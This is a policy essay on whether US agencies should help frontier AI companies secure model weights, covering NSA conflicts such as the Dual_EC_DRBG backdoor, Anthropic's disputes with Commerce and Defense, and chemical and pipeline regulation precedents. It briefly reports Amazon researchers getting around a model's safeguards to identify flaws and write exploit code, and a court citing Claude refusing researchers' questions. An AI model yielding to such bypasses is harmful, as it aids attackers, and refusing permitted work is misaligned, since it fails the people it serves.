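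Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The top of the main federal pay scale in 2025 was $195,200, slightly below the bottom of that range. A recruiter told Reuters that top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million, depending on their share awards. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience".

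OpenAI has also put a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director. Such people know how intelligence services work and whom to call in Washington. But their knowledge of current operations goes out of date after they leave, so hiring them is only a partial substitute for government warnings. The recruiter told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto," so even a good team may be overruled.

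The agencies have been shrinking. CISA went from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end. The size of the NSA's workforce is secret, but in 2025 the agency reportedly planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts. The FBI is also short of staff. Michele Rigby Assad, a former CIA officer, told Business Insider that there were far more Chinese operations in the United States than the bureau had staff to investigate, according to Azernews' *CIA officer warns US technology executives of Chinese intelligence threats*. Assad now sells counterintelligence training, so she has an interest in companies taking the threat seriously, but her claim is consistent with the FBI's own figures. In 2020 its director said it was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours.

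Helping the few frontier AI companies would not take many people. If the government sent 20 specialists to each of five companies, it would need 100, or 5 per cent of the 2,000 posts the NSA reportedly planned to cut. But people who have broken into well-defended networks for a state, or caught others doing it, are scarce. An agency that sent its 100 best to AI companies would have to take them off other work, and some might stay at the companies for the pay. The government could partly offset this by asking the companies to pay for the service, though agencies would need the authority to spend the money on staff.

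### Proposals for more help

The most detailed plan for this kind of assistance is Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy before the July 2025 Action Plan. They worry most about models that companies use internally but have not released, because Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these models than American officials do. They therefore want the government to employ people who can talk to developers and understand what the models can do.

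Covino and Delaney also want intelligence agencies to look for operations against AI developers and quickly pass on what they find, through both classified briefings and unclassified reports. CISA, the NSA and the FBI would publish and regularly update voluntary guidelines on protecting internal models. The guidelines would be patterned on the American manual for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which sorts work into levels by danger and gives precautions for each. A company could use an AI version to see which protections suit which model. RAND also defines levels, but it does not match them to models.

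One model for technical help is an Energy Department programme for electric utilities, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program. Participating utilities install sensors that collect data on traffic entering and leaving their networks. Analysts compare the data with what the government knows about attackers, including classified intelligence, and send back alerts that the utilities can use. Participants serve about three-quarters of electricity customers in the continental United States, so a voluntary scheme can reach most of an industry. An AI company might be more reluctant to join, because data on its traffic could reveal information about its customers or research.

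Covino and Delaney propose that the president designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping it. CSIS wants frontier AI companies to have that status too, and ARI made a similar proposal in 2026, arguing that no company can defend alone against weaknesses that many companies share. The designation would give officials a clearer duty to help, but it wouldn't by itself require companies to secure anything. It might also change less than its supporters expect, because information technology is already one of the 16 official sectors, with CISA as its lead agency.

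Companies are more likely to share information if it does not expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection, and CSIS urged Congress to renew it before it expired. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it about six weeks later, at first only until the end of January 2026. A company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a long-term arrangement that depends on such short extensions.

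Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) make the strongest claim about who should be responsible. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, their November article in the legal journal Just Security, argues that the government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not as a private business decision. This goes further than offering help to whoever asks, because the government would remain responsible even if a company refused. They address their proposals to the president, who can direct agencies to share intelligence or send testers without waiting for Congress. But a president generally needs Congress for new money to replace the specialists the agencies have lost, and the next president can withdraw an order that isn't backed by law.

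The June memorandum also leaves some doubt about which companies will get help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and that many see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. The partnerships are a separate part of the memorandum, so a company could lose its contracts and still get security help. But it could lose access to several existing programmes that are open only to defence contractors.

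## The risks of letting security agencies inside

A frontier AI company may turn down free help from the NSA even if it badly needs it. Its executives may fear that the agency will spy on the company, press to use its models, or hold a refusal against it when awarding the next contract. Foreign customers and foreign-born employees have their own worries, and the public would know very little about what the agency was doing at the company.

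### An agency that defends and spies

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. These jobs can conflict because fixing a software flaw protects American networks but can also close a way into foreign ones. The best-documented conflict involves Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers.

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so computers make them from numbers that look random. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating such numbers, one of which came from the NSA. The NSA's method used an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for multiplying a point by a whole number. The multiplication is easy, but working out the whole number from the result is practically impossible.

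The standard fixed two points, P and Q. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs *s* × Q, replaces *s* with *s* × P, and repeats. An eavesdropper who sees *s* × Q normally can't work out anything else. But suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

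The result is the generator's next secret number, from which the eavesdropper can compute all its later outputs and any keys made from them. The real generator discards 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, though they could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, using documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that NSA memos appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the method the default in one of its products under a $10 million NSA contract. RSA denied knowingly accepting a flawed generator. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency holds *d*, but in 2015 its research director called the agency's continued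 support for the method after 2007 "regrettable".

The weakness also helped other attackers. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the same generator. Someone had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, presumably to read the traffic themselves.

NIST dropped the generator in 2014, but distrust of the NSA continued. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two other NSA encryption methods after delegates from several allied countries questioned the agency's motives, although nobody had found a backdoor in either. Google also had reason to distrust the NSA. In October 2013, more than three years after the company reportedly sought the agency's help, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the links between Google's data centres abroad.

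Some of the NSA's help has been genuine. In the 1970s it influenced the design of DES, an American encryption standard, and for years critics suspected sabotage. Researchers later found that the unexplained design choices protected DES against an attack that was not publicly known when it was designed. But the agency also favoured a short key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key.

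For an AI company, the risk depends on the kind of help. Advice to let fewer people access the model weights can hardly contain a backdoor, and the company's engineers can judge it themselves. An encryption method or a sealed device is much harder to check. A company could reasonably accept the NSA's advice and its warnings about attackers but refuse any component its own experts cannot inspect.

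### From help to access

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all AI models. He did not name the companies it was talking to or say whether any had given it an unreleased model. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running it on government computers, or testing classified networks with it.

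The risk of theft differs between these arrangements. If the NSA uses the company's service, the weights stay where they are. Putting a copy on government computers gives foreign spies another place to steal the weights from, and the NSA has had secrets stolen before. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. One exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept to itself for more than five years, and attackers soon used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

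A company may also object to what the agency does with the model. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA has used versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and has assessed how well Mythos finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Some employees who would gladly help with the defensive work might refuse to help find weaknesses in foreign networks.

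The people who do these jobs overlap. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. As a nominee, he promised the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) a "strategic balance between the distinct roles". The two organisations share a task force for putting commercial AI models on highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that a Cyber Command officer leads it and that most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI security centre, which is also supposed to help companies protect their models. According to the NSA, Kosiba once worked in Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit. The agency's testers are useful because they have this kind of experience, so a company that wants their help can't exclude people who have spied.

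A company can keep security help separate from access to its models. A team can test the company's defences by trying to steal a dummy file, without using the model. Testing what the model can do requires using it, and developers often give the Commerce centre versions with fewer safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The company should make one agreement for security help and another for model access, and be able to end either without affecting the other.

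### From help to pressure

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order, issued under the department's export-control powers, gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality straight away, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

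The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the government has not published a rebuttal.

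The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to new models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

Those promises may not have been a condition of ending the suspension, though they look like one. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it says it favours a fair legal process for blocking unsafe releases. The order also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), so the agency was hardly using it to get more access. The order wasn't a punishment for refusing security help either. But it showed that officials can take a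 company's best products off the market in an afternoon without explaining why, and any executive offered help now knows that.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is closer to a punishment for refusal. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government rejected any restrictions, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

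Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, she permanently blocked the designation under the first statute but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

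On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system or extract data from it, and the majority held that the department did not need to prove hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges accepted as evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

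Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

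The dispute was about how the military may use Claude, not how Anthropic guards its weights, and an agency has good reason to drop a supplier whose terms it can't accept. But the ruling could matter more for security help than for that dispute. The court applied the phrase about any person manipulating a system to Anthropic itself, though the phrase describes a foreign hacker at least as well. If a company with weak defences refuses an NSA test, the department could argue that someone might tamper with the company's models, and might not need to prove ill will.

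The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos in April despite the blacklisting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company can evidently fall out with one part of the government and keep working with another, at least if it has something the other part wants.

### Customers and researchers from abroad

A foreign bank or ministry that uses Claude may dislike the idea of NSA engineers near its data, and it gains little from better-guarded weights. The reaction to the Snowden documents is some evidence of how customers respond when they learn about American surveillance. The German government ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon in 2014, and a Washington think tank predicted that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Some probably did lose business, but Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between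 2013 and 2016.

So governments may leave while most companies stay. But foreign customers have more alternatives than they had in 2013. Rasser argues that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so each unpredictable interruption gives customers a reason to switch. His example is the June suspension, which cut off customers worldwide and was unrelated to engineers helping to guard weights. A company could reassure customers by publishing a rule that government specialists may not see their data. Customers could not verify that the company followed it, but American law has long allowed the government to order companies to hand over foreigners' communications, so a few visiting engineers might add little to the danger.

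Foreign-born researchers have more to lose, because if the government helps with vetting, officials may press companies to keep non-citizens away from the most important work. Some campaigners already want more scrutiny. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, sees foreign nationals at AI companies as a security threat. Mint also mentions the former Google engineer convicted in January and the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, who is accused of planting a recorder.

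OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the share of their researchers who were born abroad. The nearest useful figures come from MacroPolo, a former American research group that studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of those working in the United States, about 37 per cent had taken their first degree in America and 38 per cent in China. The figures count degrees rather than birthplaces or passports, and they include university researchers, but they suggest that the companies would lose many good researchers if they excluded foreigners.

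If 63 per cent of researchers came from abroad and were no more likely to steal than Americans, two randomly chosen thieves would both be foreign about 40 per cent of the time (0.63 × 0.63). The two cases are therefore almost no evidence about whether foreign staff are more dangerous.

Foreign ties still matter because an intelligence service can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach. The employee may be a victim rather than a willing spy. Vetting should check for that kind of pressure in each case, and companies should limit it to the few people with sensitive access. Citizenship is a poor substitute for these individual checks. Ordinary export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so a ban based on those rules would not have covered the OpenAI engineer.

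### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a company's defences would help thieves. But officials can also use secrecy to hide a mistake, and executives can use it to hide a breach. If a government team classified its finding that a company had broken its published security promises, customers, investors and California's attorney general would not hear of it. An employee with a clearance who told them could go to prison.

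Secrecy can also let a few people misuse the most capable models. A developer may keep such a model for internal use, as Anthropic does with Model 2. If only a small group of executives and officials know what it can do, they can use it for hacking or surveillance before Congress knows there is anything to regulate. The NSA's director already leads both the spies and the military hackers, and he decides which models count as "covered" under the June testing order. This is not evidence that he has abused these powers, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if he had.

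Private influence is another danger. Rasser, who calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, objects that officials judged Amazon's report behind closed doors without independent validation. He thinks such a system favours chief executives who can reach the right officials. Amazon is not purely a competitor, since it also hosts Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, but his objection to the process still holds.

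If a company refused all government help, its executives would still control a powerful model, with even fewer people watching them. It would be better to keep the details of the defences secret but publish the existence of each agreement, its legal basis and what the agency may do with the model. Publishing this would reveal little to foreign spies.

### When an offer is free to refuse

A company can freely refuse the government's offer of security experts if saying no leaves it no worse off than if nobody had made the offer. It may go without the experts' help, but nobody should take away anything it already had, or would otherwise have received, because it refused.

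A company may accept government experts it doesn't want because it sees even a small chance of retaliation if it refuses. Suppose hosting them would cost $20 million in staff time and disruption, while refusing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing a contract worth $500 million in profit. The expected loss from refusing is $50 million, so the company accepts. It may do so even if the agency never threatens it, as long as it believes the chance is real.

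The Defense Department could offer NSA testers to a company that sells it AI. The offer is voluntary only if the people who award contracts cannot learn of a refusal or hold it against the company. They may have a fair reason to want to know, because a buyer should care whether a supplier is secure. In that case, the department should write a security standard into the contract and let the company choose its own testers, rather than present a requirement as a voluntary NSA test.

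If CISA announces that it has offered to help a company after a publicized breach, and the company refuses, customers will ask why. Most of that pressure comes from the breach, which would have raised questions anyway, and the company can answer them by hiring a respected private firm. But the announcement adds to the pressure, so the offer is acceptable only if the agency makes it privately and lets the company decide whether to mention it. Private offers could hide refusals from the public, though, and a refusal after a serious breach is one of the few signs of poor security that customers could ever see.

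Naming a company in a report to Congress because it refused government help exposes it to hearings, subpoenas and hostile legislation, so it cannot refuse without risk. Yet Congress needs some figures to judge whether a programme works. It could ask for totals without names, but there are very few frontier AI companies. If five receive an offer and one refuses, reporters will soon find out which. A report that covers several years and several kinds of help would hide the company better, but it would reach Congress too late to deal with an urgent weakness. If lawmakers want to know immediately who refuses, they should admit that they are creating a duty to accept help or explain a refusal.

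### Safeguards and their weak points

Putting a civilian agency in charge may not be enough to guard against the NSA's double role. CISA or the Commerce centre could deal with the companies and borrow NSA specialists when necessary, but NIST was also a civilian body when it relied on the NSA's expertise and published the weakened generator. The Commerce centre would have to rely on outside expertise too. Rasser puts the centre's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, also says it lacks the staff and computing power to test models rigorously, according to Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.

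Civilian departments can apply pressure too. The June order came from Commerce, and the Commerce Secretary can dismiss the centre's head at any time. Rasser proposes making the centre an independent agency, with fixed terms for its leaders and funding protected by Congress, which would make it harder to misuse for political ends. But Rasser would also give it power to restrict models, so companies might be as wary of its advisers as they are of the NSA's.

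A written agreement could name the systems that government specialists may enter, keep all data on the company's machines, and require the specialists to report every flaw they find to the company. It could also bar the government from using what the specialists learn for spying, contract decisions or enforcement. The company can use its own logs to check whether some of these terms are followed, but it cannot tell what an engineer remembers or what an agency does with a secret report.

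Courts may not reliably enforce such limits either. In Anthropic's case, the appeals court found that the Defense Department had skipped procedures the law requires before excluding a supplier, but treated this as a harmless error. An agreement should therefore let the company end the specialists' access immediately, without first winning a lawsuit. Rasser similarly suggests that emergency orders against a model should lapse unless the government produces independently validated findings by a deadline.

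Government overseers could check what the company cannot see. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can read classified files, and the intelligence committees in Congress can question officials. But a president can remove inspectors general, as Trump did with at least 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. The committees depend heavily on what agencies tell them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Rudd had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood. Warner has a security clearance, so if he did misunderstand, the public is unlikely to get a more accurate account.

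During a secondment, the specialist could answer to the company, which would set the tasks, control the specialist's login and be able to end the posting. The agency would promise not to ask for reports. This works best for jobs such as designing an isolated network, where the specialist needs little secret information. But the specialist's pay and promotion still depend on the agency, and a specialist who knows a classified fact about an attacker may be forbidden to tell the company. For a year or two after the specialist returns, the agency could keep them away from decisions about the company and from operations that would benefit from knowledge of its systems, but with so few experts available, it would be tempted to make exceptions.

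## Requiring security, offering help, or combining the two

Congress could require frontier AI companies to meet a security standard without helping them do so, or federal agencies could offer the companies security experts and let them decide what else to do. The government could also combine the two approaches in at least three ways.

| Design | Who acts first | Who pays | A company that does nothing | How it tends to fail |
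|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help alone | An agency offers or a company asks | Taxpayers pay for the experts, the company for any changes | Loses nothing | Companies that most need help don't ask, or the agency runs short of staff |
| Mandate alone | Congress, then a regulator | The company, plus taxpayers for inspectors | Faces orders and fines | Companies satisfy only the letter of the rule, or cannot buy what it requires |
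| Mandate with optional help | Congress and a regulator, then the company asks for help | The company pays for its own measures, taxpayers for experts and inspectors | Faces orders and fines | Help comes late and the company blames it for missed deadlines |
| Reward for meeting a standard | The government publishes a standard and a reward | The company, plus whoever bears the cost of the reward | Goes without the reward | The reward is worth less than the security costs |
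| Contract condition | The department that wants to buy | The company, which may recover the cost in its price | Loses the contract | Companies without contracts escape, and others protect only what the contract covers |

Mitch and colleagues rate a similar set of options. They expect a mandate to bring the most security and the best compliance, but also to burden the industry most. Contract conditions rank in the middle on all three. Voluntary cooperation scores lowest on security and compliance but burdens companies least, and an industry-run certification scheme does slightly better. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't cover a mandate combined with help.

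### What a safe harbour is worth

The government could reserve its help for companies that already meet a standard, but then the companies with the weakest security would get none. It could instead offer a safe harbour, which shields companies that meet a stated standard from some legal liability. Ohio's safe harbour, in place since 2018, gives a business that follows a recognised security standard a defence if someone sues it over a data breach.

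A safe harbour is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents. The hypothetical company described earlier is $0.7 billion a year better off without the $1 billion security measure, which would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 to 4 per cent. A theft would cost other people $95 billion. Suppose they would recover the whole sum from the company with probability *q*.

- Without the measure, the company expects to pay 0.10 × *q* × $95 billion a year in damages. With the measure and a safe harbour, it expects to pay nothing. It therefore buys the measure if *q* is above about 7.4 per cent.
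- With ordinary liability and no safe harbour, the measure saves the company only 0.06 × *q* × $95 billion a year in damages, because some thefts still happen. It then buys the measure only if *q* is above about 12.3 per cent.

The safe harbour therefore gives the company enough incentive in some cases where ordinary liability would not, but victims of the remaining thefts recover nothing. It also fails if victims can almost never prove that a stolen model harmed them, because *q* may then be far below 7.4 per cent.

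### Chemical plants after their mandate lapsed

From 2007, a federal programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required chemical plants to guard against terrorists who might steal or release dangerous chemicals. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the programme worked. The Department of Homeland Security classed some 3,200 of about 45,000 sites as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, and CISA's inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

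CISA inspected about 160 sites a month and found security gaps in more than a third of the inspections, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). Kelly Murray headed chemical security at CISA and was urging Congress to renew the programme, so she had a reason to emphasise its successes. But officials described specific faults to GAO, such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks.

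Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. It had still not renewed it by November 2026, largely because one senator objected, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Quartz reports that he wanted a system to check whether new government programmes duplicate existing ones.

That left ChemLock, a voluntary programme that offers free assessments, exercises and training. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that it had plenty of staff at first, because the roughly 100 inspectors who could no longer inspect moved over to it. Murray still called it "in no way a replacement". Six months into the lapse, CISA had missed more than 900 inspections, according to 3E. With the cuts of 2025, CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year.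 Most of ChemLock's on-site assessments stopped, so a plant that wants help may no longer be able to get it.

The lapse also ended a service the companies valued. Plants could send CISA the names of workers and visitors, and CISA compared them with the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. By July 2023, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people for about $500,000 a year. Murray says the checks identified more than ten people with possible terrorist ties over the life of the programme.

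All six companies GAO interviewed said losing these checks was their most significant problem since the lapse. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but CISA rejected it. Its officials said they had no explicit authority to restart the old service and could not predict how many sites would join a voluntary one.

If Congress authorises government vetting of AI company staff only as part of a mandate, the vetting will end if the mandate does. Congress could avoid this by authorising the help in a separate law. Checking an AI engineer for links to foreign intelligence would cost much more than a dollar, because an analyst would have to read files instead of matching a name against a list. But a company would need these checks for hundreds of people at most.

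None of this shows how much less secure the plants became. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. According to HSToday, the department had completed 3,553 inspections by May 2018, while the mandate was in force, but did not evaluate how far they reduced vulnerability. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports the department's statement that plants had increased their security measures by almost 60 per cent under the programme, but that figure includes measures that do little to stop an attack. The staff cuts further complicate the comparison, because since 2025 the plants have had neither a mandate nor a well-staffed voluntary programme.

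### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had authority over pipeline security for about two decades. For most of that time, however, it relied on voluntary guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*.

From 2003, TSA staff visited pipeline operators that agreed to a review and asked 150 questions about their security planning. TSA (2026) says it carried out 21 of these reviews a year for more than a decade. It concentrates on the 100 largest operators, which move 85 per cent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids. At that rate, it needed almost five years to visit each of them once. GAO reported that staff shortages had kept TSA from doing more. Sonya Proctor, a TSA official, told Congress that the agency at one point had only six pipeline security positions.

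Voluntary guidance also let the operators decide how much of it applied to them. TSA asked them to identify their critical facilities, which were supposed to have stronger protection. In 2018, GAO found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified none, as HSToday reported. GAO partly blamed TSA's unclear definitions, so some of these operators may not have been avoiding the work.

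In May 2021, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and the company shut down its fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. Its chief executive told Congress that the pandemic and a move to new headquarters had caused the delay.

TSA issued its first binding directive the same month, requiring operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and review their own practices. Every company covered had responded by late July, according to FCW's *TSA ramps up fuel pipeline cyber strategy* (2021). A second directive in July required them to strengthen their defences.

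Compliance with the second directive took much longer. In September 2023, an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general (DHS OIG, 2023) found that TSA had not ensured that all operators met the requirements on time. Several critical operators had missed at least one requirement. According to HSToday, TSA had no formal tracking system and could not easily say which requirements remained unmet. TSA was therefore weak on verification, one of the four elements that Mitch and colleagues consider essential.

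By January 2026, all of the roughly 100 operators had approved plans for protecting their systems and testing that protection, according to TSA. The first drafts often needed several revisions, and TSA staff worked with operators one-on-one to sort out the problems. The paperwork alone for keeping the plans and records up to date takes an operator about 800 hours a year, compared with 11 hours for a voluntary review.

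A hundred approved plans is not clearly a better result than 21 reviews a year, because the two figures measure different things. The rules require operators to have an approved plan, so nearly all of them can be expected to have one. Many operators would probably also have improved their security after the Colonial attack without being told to. And an approved plan can still be inadequate. The Record's *TSA not monitoring transportation sector efforts to stop ransomware, watchdog says* reports that in January 2024 GAO found that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them.

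The pipeline case shows fairly clearly that mandatory requirements got every large operator to take part, which almost two decades of voluntary guidance had not done. Neither industry provides a count of successful attacks before and after the change.

### Whether free help makes companies spend less

One argument against offering help is that a company will cut its own security budget if the government does some of the work for free. That depends on whether the help replaces the company's own measures or makes them more useful.

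Suppose a company would lose $5 billion in a theft and faces a 10 per cent chance of one each year. It can buy monitoring for $100 million a year that cuts the chance to 7 per cent. That saves an expected $150 million a year, so the company buys it. The government then offers free help that cuts the chance to 6 per cent without the monitoring or 5 per cent with it. The monitoring now saves an expected $50 million a year, so the company cancels it. The chance of theft falls from 7 to 6 per cent, but would have fallen to 5 per cent if the company had kept the monitoring.

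Now suppose the free help consists of warnings, which a company can use only if it has monitoring to search its systems for the signs they describe. With monitoring, the warnings cut the chance of theft from 10 to 4 per cent. Monitoring then saves the company $300 million a year, so the company has more reason to pay for it than before.

Agencies can limit the problem by offering what companies cannot buy, such as classified warnings and checks against intelligence files. They should be more careful about giving rich companies ordinary security testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic can easily pay for. A mandate also helps, because a company can't cancel monitoring that the law requires. The chemical and pipeline records count inspections and plans, not company spending, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

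### Whether a mandate makes companies hide weaknesses

A company that faces fines has a reason to hide its weaknesses from any official who might report them. If it tells an NSA engineer that an old server can still reach the model weights, and the engineer tells the regulator, the company could be fined for a flaw it was trying to fix. A company that isn't under a security mandate can admit the same flaw at less risk.

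The chemical industry provides some evidence against this. Company representatives told GAO that their long-standing contacts at CISA, which enforced the mandate until 2023, knew their plants well and that they could discuss weaknesses candidly without fear of sanctions. But GAO spoke to only six companies and a few industry bodies, and a company that had hidden something from CISA is unlikely to have told GAO. Some of the candid conversations may also have happened after the mandate ended.

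TSA coached pipeline operators and also enforced the rules, and every operator ended up with approved plans. This suggests that companies will accept help from an inspector, at least with documents they have to submit anyway. But TSA was approving plans it had helped write, which could make its staff slower to admit that a plan was poor.

Companies may withhold information because they fear it will be stolen from the regulator, not only because they fear a fine. The American Gas Association objected to TSA collecting sensitive security information from many pipeline operators, because a thief who broke into TSA could get all of it at once. An AI regulator that held detailed descriptions of every frontier company's defences would be at least as tempting a target. It could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the companies' offices and taking no copies.

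### Whether separating helpers from inspectors solves the problem

The usual remedy is to have one agency help and another inspect. American aviation has done something like this since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that the pilot reported within ten days.

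This would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are too few frontier AI companies to do the same for one of them. Experts are also scarce, so one who helps a company this year might inspect it the next.

Separating the helpers from the regulator also creates a problem when a helper discovers something serious. Suppose an NSA engineer finds that a company has certified a security control that does not exist. If the engineer has to keep quiet, the model weights remain at risk and the regulator continues to believe a false certificate. But companies will stop asking for help if the engineer reports every fault.

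A reasonable compromise would be for helpers to keep ordinary faults confidential for a fixed period, such as 60 days, while the company fixes them. After that, they would report any faults that remained. They would report deliberate deception or signs of a theft in progress immediately. The company would know these rules before it accepted help. Inspectors would run their own tests and would not accept a helper's visit as evidence of compliance. Companies would still be somewhat less open than without a mandate, but the regulator would not have to rely on what they chose to disclose.

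Pipeline regulation only partly separates enforcement from advice. TSA makes and enforces the rules, while CISA, which has more cybersecurity expertise, advises both TSA and the operators. An AI law could use the same arrangement to get by with fewer experts, but it would have to specify what the adviser may tell the regulator.

### One case under the five designs

As an example with invented figures, suppose a frontier AI company is just below SL3 and the government wants it to reach SL4 in 18 months. The company has $1.5 billion to spend on security in that time, and the move would cost $600 million. Half of that is a fixed cost for work such as designing an isolated network and specialised hardware, and the other half depends on the company's size. A newcomer with a tenth of the budget, $150 million, would have to pay the same $300 million in fixed costs and another $30 million for its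 smaller operations, so it would be $180 million short.

The deadline is tight under any design. The company could reduce the number of people with access to the weights within weeks, but it needs months to design, buy and install hardware that limits outgoing data. It also needs time for a realistic break-in test and for fixing what the testers find.

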